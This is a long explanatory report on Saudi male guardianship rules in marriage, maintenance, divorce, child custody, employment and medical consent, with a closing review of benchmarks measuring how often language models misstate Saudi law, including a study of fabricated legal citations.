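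If a 28-year-old single woman asks whether she can rent an apartment in Riyadh, the assistant should do more than describe the amendment. It should tell her that no known written rule requires her guardian's consent, that some landlords may want a man's signature, and that her relatives may still be able to involve the police or the courts. If she is leaving home because her family is violent, it should begin with the risk from her relatives.

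## Marriage, obedience and maintenance under the 2022 Personal Status Law

A 28-year-old Saudi woman can fly abroad without a guardian's consent, and no known written rule requires his consent for her to sign a lease. But she cannot conclude her own marriage contract. A male guardian does that for her, and if he blocks the marriage, she has to ask a court to replace him.

Royal decree M/73 put this rule into the Personal Status Law in March 2022, and the law took effect on 18 June. The official English translation, from the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, is titled *Family Law* (2022), so a search for "Personal Status Law" can miss it. The translation includes a notice that the Arabic text governs. The two versions differ in the article on guardians.

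### Who makes the contract

Article 13 sets five conditions for a valid marriage. The contract must identify the spouses, both spouses must consent, the guardian must take part, two witnesses must be present, and there must be no legal bar to the marriage, such as close kinship. If any condition is missing, the contract is void under article 32.

A woman's guardian makes the marriage contract on her side, as well as giving the "permission" that English-language reports usually mention. Under Article 15, he offers her in marriage aloud, and the husband accepts aloud. *The Legal Provisions of Guardianship in Marriage in the Saudi Personal Status Law* (al-Ajlan, 2025) explains that the Arabic word for the guardian's part means "offer". The English translation calls it "acceptance", as though the couple made the contract and he approved it.

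The woman's own consent is a separate condition. Under article 17, no guardian, "including the father", may marry her off without it, and the contract must record her consent. The same article ranks the possible guardians in this order: her father, a trustee he has named, her paternal grandfathers, her sons and their sons, her brothers, her nephews, her paternal uncles and their sons, and finally a judge.

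These rules apply at any age and to women who have been married before, so a 50-year-old widow whose father and grandfathers are dead would normally need her adult son to conclude her next marriage contract. A paternal cousin can also be her guardian, although he is not her mahram because he could lawfully marry her.

Article 14 also lets other relatives, up to the third degree of kinship, object if the husband's unsuitability affects them. A court then decides by considering his righteousness and local custom. In the 2015 lineage dispute, the wife's cousin sued. A first cousin is a fourth-degree relative on the usual civil-law count, so he probably could not object today. A brother or uncle still could, and custom may still include tribal lineage.

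Article 9 allows a court to authorise the marriage of someone under 18 who has reached puberty, if it is in that person's interest, though press summaries often give 18 as the minimum age. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the exception could apply to girls under 15. It cited official statistics showing that more than 15,000 Saudis aged 15 to 17 married in 2017, the overwhelming majority of them girls.

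### When a guardian refuses

If the 28-year-old wants to marry a colleague and her father refuses, she can ask the court under article 20 to take over his role. If the judge finds that the man is eligible and that her father is preventing the marriage, the judge can act as guardian, transfer the guardianship to another relative, or assign a licensed person to conclude the contract. If her father is absent or impossible to reach, article 19 lets the court pass the role to the next man in line.

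Ajel News' *Court facilitates young woman's marriage after stripping father's guardianship* (2020) describes such a case under the old system. After a father rejected many proposals, his daughter complained, and the judge transferred the guardianship so that she could marry her latest suitor. Layan Najdi, a women's counsellor in Riyadh, told The National that most women did not know the law was on their side in such disputes.

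Human Rights Watch has documented judges who deferred to a guardian's opinion of a suitor and refused the woman's application. The 2022 law leaves room for this because a suitor's eligibility depends partly on custom. If a father refuses a suitor, his daughter needs a judge to overrule him, and she can't be sure of winning.

The implementing regulations that the government published on 21 February 2025 made it easier for a woman to ask a court to transfer guardianship. According to STA Law Firm's *Legal overiew on Saudi Arabia's New Personal Status Law* (2025), article 12 of the regulations lets her apply even if nobody has proposed to her. A commercial firm's paraphrase is weaker evidence than the official text, but *Saudi Arabia's New Personal Status Law* (2025), by the international women's rights group Equality Now, reports the same change. A woman whose father has turned suitors away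 for years can therefore apply before another one proposes.

Article 13 of the regulations extends the transfer of guardianship to other women under the same guardian if the court finds him unfit or neglectful, so a younger sister could avoid having to file a second lawsuit. Article 14 allows the guardian who lost the case to conclude the marriage if the woman agrees. STA Law Firm calls this provision ironic and reports that some commentators see it as reluctance to give up guardianship. It could also suit a daughter who wants her father to perform his traditional role at her wedding once he can no longer block the marriage.

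The regulations did not remove the law's requirement for a guardian, but some reports made them sound like a new law. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Begin Implementation of Personal Status Law System* reported that the government had approved "the 41-article law" in March 2022. The law has 252 articles, and the regulations have 41. Almost three years after the law took effect, Al Amir wrote in *Saudi Arabia's new family law* (Gulf News) that the kingdom had begun implementing "the new Personal Status Law".

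A later procedure for validating marriages does not let a woman marry without a guardian, although its headline can mislead anyone who reads no further. Saudi Gazette's *Justice Ministry nods for new mechanism to validate marriage contracts* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the ministry had arranged for courts to hear requests to validate marriages "concluded without permission". These are marriages between Saudis and foreigners that lacked the state's permission.

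### Maintenance and obedience

Under article 44, everyone is responsible for their own living costs except a wife, whose husband must support her even if she has her own money. This maintenance covers food, clothing, housing and other basic needs. The amount depends on her circumstances and his means. If he doesn't pay, she can claim up to two years of arrears, and the court can order temporary payments before hearing from him. She can also ask the court to end the marriage.

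In return, article 42 requires a wife to "reasonably obey her husband". The law does not define reasonable obedience, but article 55 specifies when disobedience costs her money. A wife forfeits maintenance if, without a legitimate excuse, she does any of the following:

- refuses to have sex with her husband;
- refuses to move into the marital home;
- refuses to spend the night there;
- refuses to travel with him.

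Human Rights Watch describes maintenance as contingent on obedience. That is a fair summary, but article 55 lists only some kinds of disobedience as grounds for losing maintenance. Visiting a friend after her husband has forbidden it, for example, is not on the list. A judge could still look beyond the list, because article 251 refers judges to Sharia where the law has no specific provision.

Human Rights Watch also writes that guardianship still passes to the husband on marriage, but the law's articles on marriage never refer to him as his wife's guardian. His authority under the law comes from her duty to obey him and the threat that she will lose maintenance if she doesn't. An assistant therefore misstates the law if it tells a wife that she needs her husband's permission to leave the house, although she could lose maintenance for staying away overnight.

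Under article 43, a wife can refuse to move in with her husband until he has paid the dowry that is due and prepared a suitable home, and he must support her while she waits. Article 56 allows the marriage contract to exempt her from living with him, and if he breaks an agreed condition, she can seek to dissolve the marriage without compensating him. A woman from Jeddah who expects her husband to take a job in Riyadh would be wise to include her right to stay in Jeddah in the contract.

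Without such a condition, much depends on what a judge accepts as a legitimate excuse, which the law does not define. Violence ought to qualify, since article 42 forbids spouses to harm each other physically or emotionally, but a wife may struggle to prove it. Two women formerly married to Saudi men told Human Rights Watch that courts had rejected their text messages or voice recordings as evidence in divorce cases.

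Article 42 forbids either spouse to abstain from sex without the other's consent, which Human Rights Watch reads as implying a marital right to intercourse. A wife who refuses can lose her maintenance, while a husband who refuses for more than four months without a legitimate excuse gives his wife grounds to end the marriage. ALQST noted in November 2026 that Saudi Arabia still did not recognise marital rape as a crime.

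Article 55 itself imposes only a financial penalty and does not allow a husband to bring his wife home by force. Disobedience complaints and absence reports are the greater threat to her liberty.

Some Saudi men object that the arrangement is unfair to husbands. In a July 2026 column for Semafor, the economic commentator Wael Mahdi argued that the law still assigned household costs to men even though many wives now work. In his example, a wife earns 15,000 riyals a month and her husband 8,000, yet he must still pay the rent, groceries and school fees. He is right about the general rule, although article 59 requires a mother with means to support the children if their father fails to. Mahdi also cites 1.6 million requests to Saudi courts in 2025 to collect unpaid financial obligations. That total covers many kinds of debt, so it does not show how many husbands owe maintenance.

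### Divorce

A husband can end the marriage by declaring a divorce, without his wife's agreement or a court ruling. He must register an irrevocable divorce within 15 days. If he does not, and his wife is unaware of the divorce, he owes her compensation of at least the minimum maintenance for the period until she finds out.

A wife who wants a divorce needs either her husband's agreement or a court ruling. In a *khul'*, her husband agrees to a divorce in return for compensation, often the dowry. Otherwise, she can ask a court to dissolve the marriage on grounds such as his failure to support her, an absence of at least four months that is not for work, or harm that makes married life impossible. She has to prove the harm. If she can't and the dispute continues, two mediators try to reconcile the couple for up to 60 days. They may then decide on separation and require her to pay compensation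 of no more than the dowry.

Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the law lets women annul a marriage "unilaterally" under certain conditions. A husband cannot veto a court-ordered dissolution, but his wife must convince a judge to grant it, while he can divorce her without convincing one. The couple can agree in the marriage contract that she may divorce him on her own authority. According to Human Rights Watch, few couples do so, partly because some people consider the clause shameful and some marriage registrars refuse to include it.

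The 2025 regulations may make harm easier to prove. According to STA Law Firm, article 27 lets a court accept testimony about what is commonly known in the couple's community. This could help a wife whose neighbours know that her husband beats her, but it would be less help to a wife whose husband hides the abuse.

The firm seems to overstate another provision when it says that a woman no longer loses the right to seek dissolution by waiting. The Saudi Gazette applies this only to a condition in the husband that prevents marital relations. The newspaper's version is more likely to be right, because article 104 of the law covers exactly that situation and allows a spouse's apparent acceptance of the defect to defeat a claim.

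### Guardianship of children

After a separation, the mother has first claim to custody, the daily care of the child. The father remains the child's guardian, with authority over the child's wider affairs and money. He can name a trustee to take over when he dies, but the law gives the mother no equivalent power. If there is no trustee, a court can appoint her as guardian of the child's property.

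A mother who leaves the marital home does not lose custody for that reason alone, though a court can decide otherwise in the child's interest. She can lose it by marrying a man who is not the child's mahram, unless the marriage is in the child's interest. The 2025 regulations protect mothers of children under two from this rule.

A parent with custody also needs the other parent's consent to take the child out of the country for more than 90 days a year. This applies to fathers as well as mothers, so an assistant should not present it as a guardian's power over a woman.

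### Has guardianship ended?

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said the law reflected the leadership's commitment to reform and drew on Sharia, according to Arab News' *New personal status law reforms marriage rules according to Islamic principles* (2022). Officials also expected it to protect families and make court rulings more consistent. In the National Society for Human Rights' *The Society welcomes the Council of Ministers' approval*, the society's chairman, Khalid Al-Fakhri, called the law a "qualitative leap" that would help control judges' discretion.

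These claims are partly right. A woman can now cite a specific article that forbids her father to marry her off without her consent, or one that limits her husband's unexplained absence to four months. But judges still decide what counts as reasonable obedience, a legitimate excuse or sufficient harm. These terms matter most to women in violent or unhappy marriages, and Human Rights Watch argues that their vagueness will produce inconsistent rulings.

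Islamic jurisprudence also gave the government more than one option for the guardian's role. Al-Ajlan explains that most jurists, including those of the Hanbali school, require a guardian for a valid marriage, while Abu Hanifa, the founder of another major Sunni school, considered one recommended but not required. Both sides cite the Quranic verse that tells men not to prevent women from marrying. The majority reason that the prohibition would be pointless if guardians had no authority, and Abu Hanifa's followers reply that the verse attributes the act of marrying to the woman herself. Al-Ajlan prefers the majority view and approves of the law for following it.

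The United Nations has repeatedly objected to that choice. Saudi Arabia ratified the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) in 2000. The convention requires equal rights to enter marriage, yet a Saudi woman of any age, unlike a man, needs a guardian to contract her marriage. According to Amnesty International (2024), the committee that monitors the treaty called on Saudi Arabia in 2018 to remove discriminatory provisions on guardianship, divorce, polygamy, legal capacity and inheritance.

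The Personal Status Law that Saudi Arabia issued in 2022 still required a guardian for marriage. According to ALQST, the committee raised serious concerns in its 2024 observations that male guardianship and discrimination in family law persisted. It also criticised reprisals against women's rights defenders and inadequate protection from gender-based violence.

Rights groups argue that the law made guardianship more secure. In a November 2026 statement, ALQST said that the law "further entrenched discrimination" by codifying key elements of the system, and called for guardianship to be abolished completely. Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in 2023 and added that women's rights activists had no chance to comment because the government did not publish the draft.

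The government and its critics therefore disagree mainly about whether codification was progress. The law's text is enough to show that guardianship still exists, because a marriage is void without a guardian or a court acting in his place.

A web page from Etqan Law Firm lists "Abolishing the Requirement for Guardian Consent" among the changes made by a decision of 14 February 2023. The claim contradicts article 13, and both al-Ajlan in 2025 and ALQST in 2026 still describe a guardian's involvement as a legal requirement. A chatbot that retrieved the page could give a woman seriously harmful advice with a law firm as its source.

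The opposite exaggeration, which overstates the restrictions on women, also has a long history. The *Thematic Report on Muslim Family Law* (2019) by Musawah, an international movement for equality in Muslim families, said that guardianship made a woman "a perpetual legal minor". The phrase forcefully described the system's effects, but the report also acknowledged that women did not need a guardian's permission to work. ESCWA, the United Nations regional commission for Western Asia, records that women can now also obtain identity cards on equal terms with men.

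The law gives different answers for different decisions:

| Decision by an adult woman | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Marrying, including after a divorce | A guardian must make the offer, or a court must replace him (articles 13, 15 and 20) |
| Breaking off an engagement | Her own decision (article 2) |
| Spending her dowry | Her own decision, since the money belongs to her (article 38) |
| Leaving a marriage | Her husband's agreement or a court ruling, but not her father's consent (articles 95 to 115) |
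| Living apart from her husband | No guardian's permit, but she may lose maintenance (article 55) |
| Obtaining a passport at 21 or over | No guardian's permission |

The claim that "Saudi Arabia abolished male guardianship" overstates the reform and is false because of the first row. The other rows make "Saudi women need a guardian's permission for everything" false too, since it overstates the restrictions. An assistant can avoid both errors by saying which decision a rule applies to before describing the rule. It should tell the 28-year-old whose father rejects her colleague that she still needs a guardian to marry, that her father cannot choose a husband for her against her will, and that she can ask a court to replace him as her guardian if he blocks the match.

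## Work and medical care: when an employer or hospital asks for a guardian

A Saudi woman needs a guardian to marry, but not to take a job or have an operation. Suppose the personnel manager of an engineering firm in Riyadh asks an assistant whether he needs a guardian's consent to hire a 26-year-old Saudi woman and send her to a client in Germany. He doesn't need it for either. If the firm demands a letter from her father, it is probably breaking the Labor Law.

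### What the Labor Law requires

By 2016 the state no longer required women to have a guardian's permission to work, but employers could still ask for it without penalty. Decree M/134, which changed the passport rules in 2019, also amended the Labor Law. According to the Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development's *Summary of Labor Law Amendments* (2023), article 3 now gives citizens an equal right to work and forbids discrimination based on sex, age, disability or any other characteristic, whether in job advertisements, recruitment or the work itself.

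Article 3 does not mention guardians, but an employer who asks women for a father's signature and asks men for nothing similar is treating them differently because of their sex. Human Rights Watch wrote in August 2019 that the amendment "should make it illegal" for private employers to demand a guardian's approval, though it cited no court ruling or official statement saying so.

Other articles support this reading. Article 8 of the same ministry's *Labor Law*, an English edition of the statute, voids any condition that contradicts the law. That would cover a contract clause ending a woman's job if her father withdrew his consent. Under article 13, an employer can add terms to its internal work rules only if they do not contradict the law. Article 4 requires employers and workers to observe Sharia, which an employer might cite in response, but it contains no rule about guardians, and the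 state had already stopped asking for guardians' permission.

The protection has gaps. The equality rule in article 3 is for citizens, so a foreign woman cannot rely on it in the same way. Article 7 excludes domestic workers and family businesses that employ only the owner's relatives. A woman who works in her father's shop with only her mother and brothers therefore has no claim under article 3 if he tells her to stay at home.

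The government amended the law again in August 2020, when Decree M/5 removed two articles and added one on hazardous jobs, according to the Gulf Labour Markets and Migration programme (GLMM). The Saudi Gazette reported in February 2021 that women now had equal access to all types of jobs.

Sethi (2025), in *Amendments To The Kingdom Of Saudi Arabia Labor Law*, describes further changes for employers in 2025. Chambers and Partners' *Recent Amendments to the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia Labour Law* explains that employers must now prevent discrimination among applicants and employees on grounds including gender and marital status. A firm that asked only married women for a husband's letter would be discriminating on both grounds. If the official text is as broad as this summary, it may also help foreign women, because it refers to applicants and employees, not only citizens.

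It is less clear what happens to a firm that breaks the rule. The law's general provisions set no fine for breaching article 3 and no special complaint procedure. They do give each area a labour office, the obvious place for a woman to start. An assistant that quotes an exact fine for demanding a guardian's letter should be able to cite the article that sets it.

Human Rights Watch noted in August 2019 that the authorities had not announced any steps to enforce the ban. The OECD's *Country profile for Saudi Arabia* (2025), produced with the Saudi economy ministry, still described enforcement as the country's "current challenge" and recommended easier ways to report violations.

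### Whether employers still ask

There is good evidence that employers asked for a guardian's consent before 2019, but little on how many still do. The more recent research that the OECD cites is about families. In interviews, Saudi women without jobs said that consulting their guardian was still an important step in choosing or applying for work. Young women who were neither working nor studying said that relatives decided which jobs were suitable, which kept some of them out of professions such as medicine, where they would work with men.

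A father can therefore stop his daughter from taking a job even if the employer never contacts him. These interviews do not show whether employers still ask for a guardian's approval. An assistant can tell a woman that a firm might want her father's signature, but it has no basis for saying that most firms do.

Some guidance for employers and foreigners describes the old habit of asking for a guardian's permission as law. SHRM, a trade body for personnel managers, told its readers after the 2019 reform that guardianship laws had "required" women to seek permission to work. An undated guide from Expat Arrivals, online in June 2026, still lists working and medical treatment among the activities for which women need a guardian's permission. It correctly says that women of 21 and over can travel without it, which could easily lead a reader or a search tool to treat the whole page as current.

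Even the OECD's account of the law could mislead an assistant. Its table of reforms attributes women's right to work without a guardian's consent to the 2019 decree, which suggests that the state required consent until then. It also dates the ban on gender discrimination to 2022, although the labour ministry's summary attributes the ban to the 2019 decree.

The rules have changed more clearly for women who run their own businesses. The commerce ministry announced in 2018 that it would no longer require women to have a guardian's permission to open a business, and Fortune (2025) reports that they do not need it to lease an office or get a business loan.

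### Sending an employee abroad

At 26, the engineer can get a passport and fly to Germany without her father's permission, so the firm has no reason to collect a letter from him. She doesn't need a mahram for a business trip either. Article 3 also applies after hiring, so the firm would be taking a risk if it required a guardian's consent for women's foreign assignments but not for men's.

If the employee is 20, the firm should check with the passports directorate before it books the flight. The exemption for employees under 21 covers "official missions", in Human Rights Watch's wording, and a private company's sales trip may not qualify.

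A husband's objection to his wife's job is a matter between the couple. Article 55 of the Personal Status Law does not list taking a job as a ground for losing maintenance, but she could lose it if he moves to another city and she stays behind for her job.

### Women in the labour force

In the second quarter of 2026, 33.7% of Saudi women were in the labour force, meaning they had a job or were looking for one, and 9.6% of those women were unemployed. Narayanan (2026) reports these official figures in *Saudi Arabia unemployment falls to 3% as labor market expands*. Participation is above the 30% target in Vision 2030, the government's economic plan, but below the 36.2% that GASTAT, the statistics authority, reported for the third quarter of 2024 in *Labor force participation rate of Saudi females reaches 36.2%*.

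Unemployed women in the research cited by the OECD named childcare and housework as their main obstacles. Only 1% of Saudi three-year-olds were enrolled in early education or care in 2022, compared with an OECD average of 75%. It would therefore be a mistake to blame the fall on guardians, nor does the earlier rise prove that they had lost their influence.

The figures are also easy to mix up. The OECD's figure for 2024 is 33.5%, almost the same as the 2026 figure, but it includes foreign women as well as Saudis. Zawya published a statement from the National Observatory for Women that put Saudi women's participation at 36.3%, well above the statistics authority's latest figure. An assistant should give the date and say which women the number covers.

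### What the World Bank's index measures

Saudi officials and newspapers often cite the World Bank's index of laws affecting women's work. The World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law 2026* (2026) covers 190 economies and ten topics. Three of them bear on the personnel manager's question:

- **Work:** which laws and policies shape a woman's decision to work?
- **Mobility:** what limits her agency and freedom of movement?
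- **Pay:** what affects the jobs open to women and their pay?

The index separately scores legal frameworks, the systems that support them, and perceptions of enforcement. A country can therefore score well on its hiring law even if some employers ignore it. The perceptions score comes closest to showing whether firms obey the law, but it doesn't count how many ask for a guardian's letter.

According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Leads Region in Women’s Empowerment, Records Strongest Global Progress* (2026), Saudi Arabia came first in the Middle East and gained more points than any other country for supportive frameworks. One example, from the World Bank's regional fact sheet, is the kingdom's clear procedure for parents to apply for help with childcare costs. That may well help a mother take a job, but it doesn't affect whether an employer will ask for her husband's signature.

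The World Bank gave Saudi Arabia an overall score of 80 out of 100 in 2021, with top marks for mobility, workplace and pay, the Saudi Gazette reported. The World Bank has since changed its method, so an assistant should not compare that 80 with a 2026 score. A top mark for pay also doesn't mean that women earn as much as men. Labour regulations prohibit wage discrimination by gender, but Fortune cites a Saudi study that found a pay gap of up to 49%.

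### Who consents to medical treatment

Hospital practice has differed from the rules since the 1980s. Al-Amoudi's 2017 editorial in the Saudi Medical Journal, *Health empowerment and health rights in Saudi Arabia*, describes two cases from 1984. In one, a husband refused to let doctors perform a caesarean on his wife during obstructed labour, and she died of a ruptured uterus. In the other, a patient waited seven hours for urgent dialysis because the medical team wanted her husband's consent.

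A government resolution of the same year required doctors to get consent from the patient, "whether male or female", and regulations under a 1988 decree repeated the rule. But in one survey of 242 doctors and nurses, only 66.1% knew that the health ministry's Patient's Bill of Rights existed.

Al-Amoudi also studied who signed the consent forms for breast surgery at one hospital. Among patients aged 40 to 49, 85% signed for themselves, and male guardians signed for the rest. She suggests that some women did not know they could sign. But she notes that women often leave such decisions to a father or husband, so some guardians may have signed because the patient wanted them to.

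Other accounts say the rules themselves required a guardian's consent. In 2009 Human Rights Watch cited a Saudi newspaper report in which doctors said health ministry regulations still required a guardian's permission for elective surgery. The government denied that they did. The National later wrote that "previous regulations" had required a guardian's signature for many childbirth procedures. Al-Amoudi's account is stronger because she quotes the rules, and staff who had never read them could easily have mistaken their hospital's policy for law. *Call to end male guardianship of women*, a Gulf News article on an earlier Human Rights Watch report, also said hospitals asked for permission despite national regulations to the contrary.

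If Al-Amoudi is right, no general rule in the decades before 2019 required a woman to have her guardian's permission for surgery. An assistant's answer in 2026 that she needs it should then be classified as an overstated restriction rather than a rule repealed in 2019.

### The health ministry's rules since 2019

The ministry restated the rule several times in 2019. In January it published a list of eight childbirth matters that a woman can decide without a guardian, according to Saudi Gazette's *Ministry of Health clarifies women's rights in childbirth* (2019). The ministry's *Saudi Guidelines for Informed Consent* (2019) then set out detailed rules for public and private facilities. Under these rules, nobody can consent for a mentally competent adult without the patient's authorisation, and a pregnant woman who wants a representative can choose a female relative.

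| Treatment | Whose consent the guidelines require |
|---|---|
| Surgery on a competent adult woman, including a caesarean | Her own |
| Abortion when the pregnancy endangers her health or life | Her own, or her representative's |
| Abortion for a life-threatening fetal abnormality | Hers and the father's, with the procedure completed before day 120 |
| Necessary treatment that causes permanent sterility | Her own; staff ask her to inform her husband |
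| Non-urgent treatment of a patient aged 15 to 17 | The patient's and a guardian's or representative's |

The father's consent in the third row gives him a real say in the decision. Under the guidelines, the mother's refusal prevails if he wants the abortion, but there is no equivalent rule for when she wants it and he refuses. He has this role as the child's father, so the mother's own father or brother could not take his place.

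In press accounts, husbands had wider powers. A doctor told Arab News that sterilisation required both spouses' approval, and a lawyer in the Saudi Gazette listed removal of the uterus as an exception to a woman's right to decide. The guidelines contradict both when the treatment is medically necessary. They require only that a married patient of either sex be asked to inform the other spouse.

The word "guardian" can also mislead. The guidelines use it for someone who consents for a child or for a patient who lacks mental capacity, and they rank the patient's mother third, after the father and paternal grandfather. Many passages refer to consent by "the patient, his guardian, or his representative". If a search tool extracted one of these passages without the definitions, readers could think that every woman needs a male relative's approval.

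In August 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that hospitals still required a guardian's approval for reproductive surgery, including abortions needed to save a woman's life. That November, *Guardian’s consent for a woman to be treated canceled* (Hazzazi, 2019) reported from unnamed sources that the ministry had told its facilities to stop requiring a guardian's approval to treat adult women. The article quotes earlier regulations that already required the consent of the adult patient, "whether he is a man or woman", so the directive looks more like another attempt to make hospitals follow them than like the repeal implied by the headline.

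There is little evidence of what hospitals have done since then. The OECD mentions a government campaign to inform people of their rights, and warns that a wife's duty to obey her husband under the Personal Status Law may influence her decisions about her health. The OECD does not measure how often hospitals ask for a husband's signature.

If a hospital asks a 30-year-old woman for her husband's signature before a planned caesarean, an assistant should tell her that the ministry's guidelines require only hers. She can ask for the quality or risk manager, whose job under the guidelines includes reporting violations to senior management. If she needs treatment urgently and her husband is willing to sign, she should let him and complain afterwards.

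## How often models misstate Saudi law: the nearest test, and how to count errors on guardianship

No published study in English appears to have counted how often AI assistants misstate Saudi guardianship rules, though an Arabic-language study or a company's internal audit may exist. The answer on Mahkamaty with the invented article is a real error, but one answer doesn't give a rate. Researchers have tested models on Saudi culture, Arabic legal texts and a Saudi data protection law. The data protection test comes closest to measuring errors about guardianship.

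### What existing benchmarks measure

Researchers compare models by giving them a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) sorts Arabic cultural benchmarks into tests of safety, cultural knowledge, bias and dialect. A model could do well on all four kinds of test without knowing who can apply for a Saudi passport.

*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes a filter that scores chatbot answers for harm and for fit with Arab norms, and "Male Guardianship Laws" is one of the topics used to generate its training examples. Human raters also scored 1,448 answers to culturally sensitive questions, giving about a quarter of them less than three out of five. But those ratings measure fit with Arab norms, which the researchers deliberately put ahead of factual accuracy. A polite answer that repeats the old travel rule could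 therefore score higher than an accurate one that tells a woman how to have her father replaced as guardian.

*Saudi-Alignment Benchmark* (Alhassoun, Alkhanen and colleagues, 2025) contains 874 questions in Arabic, drawn from official sources that include the Labor Law. Some cover hiring and behaviour between men and women at work, and GPT-4 got 90.3% of the workplace questions right. The benchmark has no guardianship category, so that score doesn't show how GPT-4 would answer a personnel manager's question about a father's letter. GPT-4 is also an older model.

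In the same study, GPT-4 answered about 80% of the factual questions correctly when it could choose from three options, but only 63% when it had to fill in a blank. A woman who types a question into a chatbot gives it no options, so a multiple-choice test would probably overestimate the chatbot's knowledge.

*ArabLegalEval* (Hijazi, AlHarbi and colleagues, 2024) used two language models to write more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions from Saudi regulations and circulars. None of the benchmark's three groups of tasks is specific to guardianship or to amended rules, and each answer in such a key is only as current as the document behind the question. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tests knowledge of historical legal works, so it would not show whether a model knows the Saudi law of 2022.

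The most recent study, *Statutory Article Retrieval from Arabic Judicial Narratives* (Shibli, Alhothali and Alharigy, 2026), does use the Personal Status Law. It gave search systems 200 invented Saudi divorce cases and asked them to find the articles that applied, searching all 252 articles of that law and the 129 articles of the Law of Evidence. It scored each case by the position of the first correct article in the results: 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, a third for third, and so on, with 0 if none appeared in the top ten.

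The best ordinary system averaged 0.849 on the Personal Status Law, so it usually put a correct article at or near the top, but it averaged only 0.001 on the Law of Evidence. That score rose to 0.696 when a language model first split each case into separate legal issues and the system searched the Law of Evidence separately. A wife who must prove harm to obtain a divorce may need both laws, and a simple search could miss one of them. The study doesn't show how well an assistant would answer a short question from the public, because the cases averaged 265 words of formal Arabic and the systems only had to find articles.

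### The data protection test

The closest available evidence comes from *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026). Noura Alrajeh, a researcher at King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah, compared models' knowledge of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has 99 articles, with their knowledge of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law, which has 43.

She wrote 60 questions about each law, in Arabic and English versions. They fell into four groups:

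- 24 direct questions asked which article governs a subject, such as sending data abroad.
- 9 questions paired an article with its correct subject and asked the model to confirm the match.
- 9 questions paired an article with the wrong subject.
- 18 trap questions asked for an article that does not exist, such as the one that supposedly sets a deadline found only in the implementing regulations.

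Alrajeh ran the test in early July 2026 on three models that anyone could use for free: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The models answered from stored knowledge alone. Her instructions let them reply that they were unsure or that no such article existed, so they did not have to guess. A program marked the replies against a key she had checked against the official texts.

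The plan required 720 answers, but limits on free use stopped collection at 372, only 55 of them from Gemini. Because the questions ran in random order, the missing answers should not bias the results toward one law or language.

| Model | Answers | All GDPR questions correct | All Saudi questions correct | Direct GDPR questions correct | Direct Saudi questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
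| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 164 | 89% | 29% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 | 91% | 32% | 94% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 93% | 46% | 100% | 40% |

On the direct Saudi questions, the models cited the wrong article 60% to 77% of the time. A layperson would have trouble spotting these errors. On the answerable Saudi questions, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the models never gave a well-known GDPR article number for the Saudi law.

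The language of the question had no clear effect. Nemotron and Gemini did slightly better in English and GPT-OSS slightly better in Arabic, but all three differences were small enough to be due to chance. A Saudi woman may therefore not get a more reliable answer by switching to English.

The trap questions are the most relevant to guardianship. The models correctly declined to name an article in 89% of answers to GDPR traps, but in only 50% of answers to Saudi ones. They did worst on questions about deadlines that are in the Saudi implementing regulations and not in the law itself, attributing the deadline to an article of the law in six of nine answers. Models might make a similar mistake about travel, because the rule that adults aged 21 and over need no permission is also in implementing regulations.

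Alrajeh also asked about article 32 of the Saudi law, which a later decree had repealed. Two of the four answers described its contents as though it were still in force. This is the only part of the test that directly measures outdated answers, and four answers are too few to estimate a rate reliably. By a standard calculation, two out of four is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 93%.

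When a question linked an article to the wrong subject, the models accepted the link in 10 of 52 answers (19.2%), rejected it in 63.5%, and did neither in the rest. They confirmed correct links only 57.7% of the time, so these results don't show that they tend to agree with the user. In many cases they probably did not know the article.

The models also gave confidence scores from 0 to 1. These averaged 0.95 for correct answers and 0.91 for fabricated citations, meaning citations of a wrong, nonexistent or repealed article. Trusting only answers with a score of at least 0.8 would have let through 91% of the fabrications. Alrajeh recommends checking every cited article against the official text before the user sees the answer. That would catch Mahkamaty's invented article, but not an assistant that tells a woman to ask her father for a passport and cites nothing.

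### Why these error rates do not apply to guardianship

Alrajeh's test gives good reason to suspect that the models she tested are much less reliable on some Saudi laws than on famous European ones. But her percentages are a poor estimate of how often an assistant would misstate guardianship rules.

The main problem with Alrajeh's test is that it asked for article numbers. A model may correctly state that a 30-year-old Saudi woman can travel alone but be unable to cite the provision that allows it. Mahkamaty's AI account would have failed a similar test even though its practical advice was correct.

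The 2019 travel reform is also much better known than the data protection law. Newspapers around the world reported it, so the new rule probably appears many times in models' training data, which should make errors on guardianship rarer. But the training data also includes many older pages that describe the exit permit as current law, and there can't be nearly as many outdated pages about article 32. Those older pages should make errors on guardianship more common, and we can't tell from Alrajeh's results which effect is larger.

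Alrajeh's comparison also includes only one law from each place. The Saudi law is newer than the GDPR and less widely discussed, and either difference could explain the gap, regardless of country. She attributes the gap to how often each law appears in training data, which is plausible, but she did not measure what the training data contained.

Finally, she tested no leading paid model, switched off Gemini's extended reasoning and did not let any model search the web. Gemini's score of 40% on direct Saudi questions is probably based on only about ten answers. A paid assistant with web search could do much better, but nobody seems to have published a score for one on this subject.

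### A direct count with 400 answers per model

A fairly small test could measure how often models misstate Saudi guardianship law. The tester would choose 20 facts about guardianship and ask about each in five wordings, in Arabic and English, with web search on and off. That makes 20 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 400 answers for each model.

The facts should cover the situations that people ask about. One possible set is:

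| Subject | Five facts to test |
|---|---|
| Travel | Renewing a passport at 30; going abroad at exactly 21; going abroad at 19; whether a holiday requires a mahram; a divorced mother with a custody deed applying for her child's passport |
| Home | Booking a hotel room; signing a lease; whether article 169 requires an immediate return to a mahram; what police now do after an absence report; leaving prison without a guardian |
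| Marriage | Who makes the contract; whether a father can marry off his daughter without her consent; what she can do if he refuses a suitor; losing maintenance for refusing to move in with her husband; whether she needs her father's consent to divorce |
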